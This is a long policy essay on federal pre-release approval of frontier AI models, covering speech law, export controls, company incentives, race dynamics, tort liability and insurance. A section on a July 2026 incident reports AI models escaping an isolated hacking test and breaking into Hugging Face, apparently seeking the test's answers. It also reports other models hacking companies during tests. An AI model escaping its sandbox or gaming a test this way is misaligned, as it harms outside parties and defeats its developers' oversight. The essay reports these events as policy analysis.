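Anthropic received a compulsory order with a threat of penalties, while OpenAI received a request. That looks like favouritism, especially since OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract just as Anthropic's negotiations were collapsing. Timing could also explain the difference. Fable 5 was already on the market when officials heard the warning and GPT-5.6 was not, so officials had more time to negotiate with OpenAI. Because the cases differ in several ways, nobody can isolate the effect of hostility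 toward Anthropic. A fair comparison would need a published test that both models had taken, and no such test exists. Because of this secrecy, honest officials can't show that they acted fairly, and bias is hard to detect.

Officials can also abuse a review without blocking anything. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" but denies it to the Democratic National Committee. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that choosing trusted partners lets officials favor some organizations over others, though they think the security benefits of early access outweigh that drawback.

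Fear of retaliation may also keep people quiet about risks. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. A federal review would depend on such employees to speak frankly about their companies' models, and they are less likely to do so if the reviewing office can also punish the company.

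### Is releasing a model like publishing?

A release veto might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that this would harm national security. Courts would probably strike down most forms of pre-release approval if they saw releasing a model as like publishing a book, but Congress would have much more freedom if they saw it as more like selling a machine.

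The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code was speech because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It found the export rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final answer and allowed no appeal to a court.

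The decision never became binding precedent, because the full court cancelled it by agreeing to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. Other courts have since held that code both expresses ideas and does things, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech.

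Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to frontier models. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with one another. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument and because they serve as instructions to a machine, much like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the judges left that question open. Their conclusion about weights is a reasonable prediction, but no court has confirmed it yet.

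Mark and Scher also consider the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so what it does may be inseparable from what it expresses. They reply that weights do not carry ideas from one person to another. But they accept that the First Amendment probably covers text that people produce with a model, and that it protects listeners as well as speakers. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Americans have a right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. So users might be able to challenge a ban on a model even if its developer could not.

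A rule's purpose would probably matter a great deal in such a case. A rule blocking models that can break into banks would target a capability, as the DVD order did, but officials who blocked a model because of its answers about immigration would be censoring opinions. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly make demands about such answers as a condition of release.

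### What Freedman would require

Even if a model counts as speech, Congress might still be able to create a licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for a Baltimore cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, but it still allowed states to license films if they provided three safeguards. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either license the film or go to court. In court, the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly.

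Mark and Scher call a licensing system for AI releases an "administrative prior restraint" and think courts would probably permit it. They work for organisations that want to restrict dangerous AI, so they may be optimistic. Still, it is easy to imagine safeguards for such a system. An agency might have 30 days to test a frontier model, after which the company could release it unless officials had persuaded a judge to block the release. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so officials would not have to publish their test questions. The June controls on Fable 5 had none of these safeguards.

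But *Freedman* would rule out the system Kevin Hassett had in mind when he compared AI models to medicines. A drug company must prove its product safe and wait for an answer, however long that takes. Under *Freedman*, the government carries the burden of proof and loses if it misses its deadline. That is more like a power to suspend than like drug approval, and it is fairly close to Thierer's rule that officials should have to make a compelling case against an invention. The Supreme Court demands less of permit systems that don't depend on the content of speech, such as those for events in public parks, but even these need clear standards and access to a court.

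### Can export law reach American users?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, including the transfer of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. It contains no general power to stop an American company from serving Americans at home, and the June letter did not claim one. The Cato Institute points out that Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users in time. If developers learn to check nationality quickly, a similar order would leave most Americans with access. That would weaken any claim that the order violates Americans' rights, and officials might issue such orders more readily because the domestic disruption would be smaller.

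Access to a hosted model is also a doubtful fit for the definition of an export, because the user receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The department's rules on transfers to foreigners within the country cover technology and source code but not object code. To justify a ban, the government would probably have to argue that some answers, such as working instructions for an attack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument is plausible for a few answers but weak for the recipes and spreadsheets that make up much of a model's work.

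Courts may never resolve these doubts. An Anthropic customer sued in June over controls that the commerce secretary lifted a week later, and judges usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect. The 2018 export law also exempts the Commerce Department from the statute that courts ordinarily use to strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Anthropic used that statute successfully against the Pentagon in California. To overturn an export order, it would have to show that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution, which is harder.

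Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law to create a lasting approval system, because of the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine. When an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance, the Court expects Congress to have clearly granted that power. Congress did not mention AI models in the export law, so the law is a weak legal basis for controlling every frontier release.

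### Would a statute leave less room for abuse?

Politics can shape AI policy even without a regulator. David Sacks held no White House job when he helped stop the May executive order with a phone call. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that stopping the order left in place what Ball calls an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials get access to models through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. A company with a friend in the White House does well under such a system, whether or not its model is safe.

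The Cato Institute, which has long opposed federal approval, comes to a similar conclusion. It expects any vetting agency to suffer from capture and politics, and complains that the Food and Drug Administration can impose extra reviews for political reasons. Yet it judges the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". An agency acting under a statute would at least have to publish its reasons, hear criticism and allow appeals. Cato wants Congress to set narrow limits that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The two institutes disagree about how much the government should do, but both prefer a written law to the discretion officials exercise now.

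The Pentagon dispute shows that a written law may not be enough. Both supply-chain statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth announced the decision on social media before his department had written its justification, and the record before Lin does not show which milder measures the department considered. The 2018 law normally requires officials to hear the supplier first, but lets them act at once when they see an urgent threat to national security. Officials who wanted to block a frontier model could nearly always describe the threat as urgent.

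The speed of a court's ruling matters as much as the right to appeal. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin suspended the Pentagon's actions under the older law 17 days later. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the newer law, citing the ongoing military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. Even on an expedited schedule, it took 200 days from filing to decide the case. A model that spends six months at the frontier would be out of date by then, so its developer could lose the market even if it won the case. To protect developers, a statute would have to make a block expire within weeks unless a judge examined the evidence and agreed to extend it.

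## Do AI companies bear enough of the harm to release safely on their own?

If a federal power to block releases is hard to limit, the government could instead rely on the companies' own caution. Lyons thinks this already works. He argues that developers know their models better than anyone else, and that when the stakes are high they have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police". His main example is Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back without a government order.

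AI companies have good economic reasons to exercise some caution. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' records, and a developer whose product causes an expensive accident may have to pay for the damage. For such reasons, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect safer systems to be worth more in the market (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019).

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to rival firms building products on it. These firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the developer may spend too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work brings to everyone further down the chain. Frontier developers that sell access to their models are in the same position as the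 developer in Tsoy's model.

These incentives work best on faults that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. A hospital harmed by a model it never bought can't punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They still have reason to fear a catastrophe that would ruin them, but their own losses may be much smaller than everyone else's.

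### The most a company can lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explained why the prospect of ruin can be a weak deterrent. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as costing $30,000, since nobody can collect more than that. Shavell also considers an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

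The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Let G be the company's gain from the release and W what the company is worth. As in the formula for delays, p is the chance of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. A company that considers only its own money releases the model when

G > p × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) means whichever of the two is smaller. Society as a whole gains only if

G + S > p × H

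where S is the benefit to everyone else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion would gain $5 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it goes ahead. The expected harm to everyone is $20 billion. If other people gain $10 billion from the release, the total benefit is $15 billion and the release is a mistake. If they gain $30 billion, the total is $35 billion and the release is right, even though the company ignored 95% of the potential harm.

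The asset limit also weakens a company's incentive to spend on safeguards. Suppose this company could halve the risk by spending $2 billion. It would save only $0.5 billion in expected losses, so it would choose not to, even though the safeguards would prevent $10 billion of expected harm to society. If others gain $10 billion from the model, the safeguards would turn a release that is harmful on balance into a beneficial one, with a total benefit of $15 billion against $12 billion in safeguard costs and remaining expected harm.

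A value of $100 billion is too low for the largest developers. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that analysts expected OpenAI to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. In the example, a company worth that much would expect to lose $10 billion, twice what it stood to gain, so it would hold the model back.

| Company's worth | Benefit to others | What the company does | What is best for society |
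|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | Releases | Hold back |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | Releases | Release |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | Holds back | Hold back |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | Holds back | Release |

In the last row, the company is too cautious because it has a lot to lose and can't collect most of the benefit. The asset limit is therefore a better argument for overseeing small developers than large ones. This doesn't fit either side's position well, since opponents of approval worry most about the burden on small developers, and many supporters would exempt them.

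But even a very valuable company may not expect to lose everything in a catastrophe. Investigators might fail to trace the harm to its model, or the company might survive the lawsuits. If the trillion-dollar company expected to lose only 30% of its value, its expected loss would be $3 billion and it would release the model. The formula also leaves out managers' concern for their own lives and families. That concern would probably make them more careful about an engineered disease than the formula predicts, though still less careful than if they counted everyone else's lives too.

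### Benefits that the company doesn't collect

Defenders of free release can reply that S is usually very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If that share held for the release in the example, the company's $5 billion would imply a total benefit of $250 billion, and the release would be worthwhile unless the chance of a catastrophe exceeded 12.5%.

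A developer that ignores some of a model's harm also ignores most of its good, and nobody can tell from the harm alone whether the ignored harm outweighs the ignored good. This is a strong argument against banning a model outright because its developer ignores some of the harm. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations and includes benefits that arrived years later, when competitors copied those innovations. A particular model may do much better or worse.

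The reply is weaker against a short delay. If the $250 billion arrived evenly over five years, a month's delay would cost about $4 billion. If developers used that month to halve a 1% risk of a $2 trillion catastrophe, they would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. The delay would look worse if most of the benefit came in the first few months, or if the extra testing found nothing. Either way, the company has little reason to weigh the two, because other people would bear most of the $4 billion loss and nearly all of the $10 billion in expected harm.

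### How a race changes the decision

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Askell and colleagues argue that competitive pressure can reduce spending on safety even where the law and the market reward that spending.

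A simple game with invented numbers shows how. Two companies, A and B, have each finished a model and can release it now or test it for another month. If they make the same choice, each earns $5 billion from sales. If only one releases now, it takes $3 billion of the other's business. Each early release also adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both companies. Each company is worth $100 billion, so every early release costs each an expected $1 billion.

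| | B tests for a month | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for a month** | A gets $5 billion, B gets $5 billion | A gets $1 billion, B gets $7 billion |
| **A releases now** | A gets $7 billion, B gets $1 billion | A gets $3 billion, B gets $3 billion |

Whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off if it releases now. B faces the same choice, so neither tests, and each ends up with $3 billion instead of $5 billion. A company without a rival would spend the month testing, because releasing early would bring it no extra sales and an expected loss of $1 billion. The race leaves both companies worse off, even though the table doesn't count any harm to outsiders.

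The companies in this example race because releasing early wins $3 billion of a rival's business and adds only $1 billion of risk. If each company were worth $1 trillion, the added risk would cost it $10 billion, and both would test. They would also test if being first brought in less than $1 billion, perhaps because customers could easily switch a month later.

Companies also face this choice repeatedly. A company that releases early gains $2 billion once, but it loses $2 billion in every later round if its rival then stops testing too. Two patient companies could therefore both keep testing without any agreement, as long as each could see what the other was doing. Restraint is harder when the damage takes time to appear. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which unsafe development earns a higher payoff in every round, and the only penalty comes later through accumulated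 risk.

### Can rivals slow down together?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies would slow down without a government to make them. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and each company can speed up or pause at any time. If either company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies race when that risk is low, but when it is high, a company that has moved too far ahead will pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

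This model gives some support to people who want the government to stay out, since it shows that selfish companies may restrain themselves. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder because a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But the companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they could easily keep racing at a level of risk that would appal everyone else.

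Gan (2026) is less hopeful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three developers during the period between the first AI that can automate the engineering of new AI and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get through this period. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one developer slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the world would be much less safe than if the rule bound all three.

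Gan's figures illustrate how a race works and are not a forecast. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce the assumed pace. The calculation leaves out customers' gains from getting better AI sooner, so 69 months could be much too slow for society. It also covers only the speed of development, which release rules would affect only indirectly. The finding about a single cautious company depends less on the exact numbers and is the more serious problem for self-policing.

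On September 29, 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan accepts that the audits could lower the risk but expects the race to continue as before, because each company would still gain as much from getting ahead.

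Antitrust law restricts deals among competitors, so a firmer agreement between AI companies could break it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill in July to settle how that law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Even self-regulation may therefore need some help from Congress.

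### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI harmed outsiders without releasing anything. It was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it had isolated from the internet, and it had reduced their usual refusals to measure everything they could do. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) believes they were looking for the test's answers. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

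Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company's staff stopped the intrusion before they knew its source. OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts on other services during the incident. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet.

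Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still had to deal with the consequences, so this was an externality. But the asset limit doesn't explain it, because OpenAI could have paid for the known damage many times over. OpenAI seems to have misjudged what its models would do. It had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. When it extended the monitoring afterwards, it estimated that this would take roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company might skip such an expensive precaution because it underestimates the danger, or because its rivals skip it too. The public evidence doesn't show which was true of OpenAI.

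Critics of self-regulation used the break-in to argue for binding rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations cited the summer's incidents and asked that the government, not the companies, set safety standards. The incidents show that a company's mistakes can harm outsiders, but they are a poor argument for pre-release approval. OpenAI wasn't trying to release the prototype, and if officials demanded more tests of hacking ability, they would create more occasions for such accidents. The organisations also asked for independent evaluation of how companies develop AI, which comes closer to addressing what went wrong.

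The innovators can also cite this incident. According to Lau and colleagues, defenders contained the intrusion with help from GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. A rule that kept such models off the market would have denied them that help.

### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also shown restraint. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security had brought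 "great cost and delays to frontier research".

No federal statute required this, and OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, didn't join in. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the simple game, a company in OpenAI's position would have carried on. OpenAI stopped, which is good evidence for Lyons and fits the finding that a very valuable company has a lot to lose from a catastrophe.

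OpenAI probably paused partly because it had already promised to. Its safety policy committed it to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it thought Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. However, the company was already rewriting the policy. The new version may be stricter, but a company that writes its own rules can also relax them when they become expensive.

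OpenAI also acted under the threat of government intervention. On July 23, two days after it admitted its part in the break-in, two congressmen introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. In August a coalition of states wrote to the company to demand transparency, and Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Winter and Bullock list fear of a regulatory backlash among companies' reasons to avoid disasters. If the government promised never to intervene, that reason would disappear, so the pause is weaker evidence of how companies would behave if left alone.

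### Warnings from company staff

Some of the people who know the models best doubt that their employers are careful enough. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

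Resignations can make a company more careful, because the people who leave are hard to replace. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. But when staff resign over safety, fewer people remain at the company to object next time.

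Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. Nobody can check that estimate, but it can illustrate the effect of the asset limit. If companies release 20 frontier models a year, and a 10% risk is spread evenly over the decade's 200 releases, each release carries a risk of about 0.05%. A company worth $1 trillion would then expect to lose about $0.5 billion per release, which a profitable model would easily cover. The expected harm to the world would be more than $50 billion per release, even counting only the loss of one year's global economic output, which is over $100 trillion, and no lives. An even split is crude, since most of the risk would presumably come from later models. Still, a high valuation gives a company good reason to be cautious about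 a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster, but little reason to avoid a much smaller chance of a far worse one.

Many insiders have asked for government help. In July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development. They wanted governments to be able to buy time if systems became too powerful to manage safely, though they didn't ask for a pause. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

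Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A company might ask for intervention because it wants to be careful but fears its rivals, or because it wants to keep new competitors out. OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence of sincere concern, since a company that wanted only protection from competitors would have had little reason to delay its own largest training run.

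## Can lawsuits and insurance replace approval before release?

Many opponents of approval rely on courts to increase what a company would lose from a catastrophe if it doesn't already expect to lose enough. Lyons argues that each lawsuit would also show which abilities and design choices had caused an injury. He admits that relying on lawsuits would be slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it would adapt better as the technology changes.

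How much a lawsuit deters depends partly on what the victim has to prove. Under negligence, the usual rule in American law, a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, it pays for any harm it causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that in a simple case both rules lead a company to take the right amount of care. But under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it does too much of the risky activity. A developer that ran every reasonable test might owe nothing when a model still caused a disaster, so the law would give it no reason to release fewer models.

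### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge about frontier models than regulation does. The developer knows its own model best, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge, whereas an official writing a rule has to acquire it first. The government knows more about a few dangers, such as the plans of foreign hackers.

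Ability to pay favours liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for catastrophes, since a company can't lose more than it is worth.

A developer also has a good chance of avoiding a lawsuit. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used, and if they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of it. A hospital that does identify the model still has to prove that the model caused the harm. The developer can answer that the criminals were to blame, or that another company's model would have worked just as well. Some harms are too small for each victim to sue over. If an attack on a payment system costs ten million people $40 each, the total is $400 million, but no victim will hire a lawyer to recover $40. Someone has to combine the claims in a class action or a suit by the state.

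Liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas a testing office has to spend money examining harmless models too. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal process costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

When a chatbot gives a small business bad tax advice, these conditions mostly favour liability. The business knows what went wrong and whom to sue, and the developer can pay. After a catastrophe, the developer may be unable to pay or may never be sued, and either possibility weakens the deterrent. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly regulated in important respects. He wasn't writing about AI, and direct regulation can be much milder than requiring approval, such as a duty to keep records.

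### When the culprit might escape

Suppose a model causes $8 billion of harm, and there is a one-in-four chance that a court identifies the developer and holds it liable. The developer's expected payment is $2 billion, so it has reason to ignore three-quarters of the harm when it decides how careful to be. The standard remedy, as Shavell describes it, is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that a court holds the developer liable. Here the court would award four times the harm, or $32 billion, which raises the expected payment to the full $8 billion.

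But a company worth $20 billion can't pay $32 billion. It can pay at most $20 billion, a quarter of the time, so its expected payment stops at $5 billion however high the court sets the damages. If H is the harm and W is what the company is worth, its expected payment with the multiplier is

min(H, q × W)

The multiplier therefore restores the full incentive only for harms up to q × W.

| Chance that a court holds the company liable | Largest harm fully deterred, company worth $20 billion | Largest harm fully deterred, company worth $1 trillion |
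|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| 25% | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $50 billion |

Better detection can deter a company when higher damages can't. If investigators traced the harm to the smaller company half the time, double damages of $16 billion would be enough, and the company could pay them. Anyone who wants lawsuits to replace approval therefore has good reason to support rules that make developers keep usage records and report serious incidents.

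High multipliers may also discourage companies from admitting their part in a disaster. A company that discovers it contributed would owe four times the harm if it said so, so courts would have to reduce damages for companies that come forward. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face shut down the July attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. If OpenAI had not disclosed the link, Hugging Face might have struggled to prove who was responsible.

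### Making near misses expensive

Multiplying damages does not help with the worst catastrophes, because the company could not pay even the basic damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to collect the money earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

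Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. Suppose also that for every 10,000 such accidents, we expect one catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. Each small accident then represents $1 billion of expected harm that no court could collect. Under Weil's proposal, the company would pay that $1 billion on top of the $10 million. This would give it a strong reason to prevent the small accident, and doing so might also prevent the catastrophe.

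Weil would combine this with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that can injure outsiders even when people are careful. Strict liability would make developers pay for the risk that remains after reasonable care, but it can weaken their incentive to take care when they can't pay in full. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and could halve that chance for $150 million. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company only $100 million in expected payments, so the company wouldn't take it. Under negligence, the company would owe nothing if it took the precaution and an expected $200 million if it didn't, so it would spend the $150 million. But this depends on a court recognizing that the precaution was reasonable, which is hard with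 such a new technology.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises objections to Weil's punitive damages. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the loss. It may also be hard to find small accidents that reliably accompany the large risk. And juries would send companies inconsistent signals. If one jury put the ratio at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, the same accident would cost a company $10 billion in the first court and $100 million in the second.

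Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if companies expected near misses to be rare. That is a serious limit in biology, where the first sign of trouble could be an outbreak. It matters less for AI agents that escape from tests, since such incidents were common in 2026. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agrees that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could block the specific websites its agents had attacked before. Weil proposes basing the damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

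Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see them as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. This describes the aim of liability well, but his version needs judges or legislatures to change the law first, and while they decide, companies will release many more models under the existing rules.

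### Insurers as private inspectors

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money when the developer is careless, so it has a reason to oversee the company. Suppose it sells $10 billion of cover and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. It must charge at least $100 million a year. If its engineers inspect the developer's safeguards and lower the estimate to 0.5%, the insurer can offer a $50 million discount, which rewards the developer for its safeguards every year, before any accident or verdict.

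Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Otherwise, full cover would encourage carelessness, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers therefore usually leave part of the loss with the customer. A developer may also have little reason to buy enough cover. If it is worth $5 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, its expected loss without insurance is $50 million. Full cover would cost at least $200 million, mostly to pay for harm that the developer could not have paid for itself.

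Some insurers have begun to sell policies for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites an AI liability product from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, and notes that older kinds of policy may also cover some claims. Other insurers are limiting their exposure. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general business policies. An insurer that excludes these harms has no reason to inspect for them. The exclusion also leaves the customer's own money at risk, which may make the customer more careful, but only about losses up to what the customer is worth.

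Even willing insurers have limited funds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses a figure of about $20 billion for the damages they could feasibly cover in full or in large part. That would pay for a very serious cyberattack but only 1% of a $2 trillion catastrophe, and no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. An insurer that can lose at most $20 billion has the same weak incentive to prevent larger harms as a company worth $20 billion, so insurers are likely to be most useful for overseeing medium-sized risks.

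A government could make insurance compulsory. Weil proposes cover that scales with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Someone would have to measure those abilities before release to set the amount of cover. If companies needed a policy to release a model, insurers could block the release by refusing to sell one. Competing insurers would probably be quicker than a federal agency and harder for a president to influence. But a start-up that no insurer would cover could not release its model, just like one waiting for a licence.

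### How the government came to back nuclear accidents

Nuclear power shows what can happen when possible losses exceed what private insurers will cover. In the 1950s, insurers offered American reactor owners $60 million of coverage, far less than a severe accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build without more protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and added $500 million of government coverage to the private insurance.

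Coverage for nuclear accidents now has three layers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. In a $100 billion accident, the private layers would pay about $13.5 billion. The other $86.5 billion or so would fall on taxpayers, or on the victims if Congress declined to pay.

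*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this a success. The limit on their losses persuaded insurers to enter the market, utilities got the cover they needed to invest, and the government has made a modest profit. But that profit is weak evidence that the government charged enough. No American accident has yet exhausted the private layers, so the government's backstop has not had to pay out and would have made money at almost any price.

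The layer of nuclear insurance that the industry shares is a more promising model for AI. If six developers had to split a $13 billion bill equally after an accident at any one of them, each would owe about $2.2 billion and would want to know how carefully the others worked. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also draws lessons from nuclear power, including compulsory cover and inspections by the insurers' engineers. But these arrangements work alongside federal licensing. Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the nuclear precedent doesn't show that insurance can replace approval.

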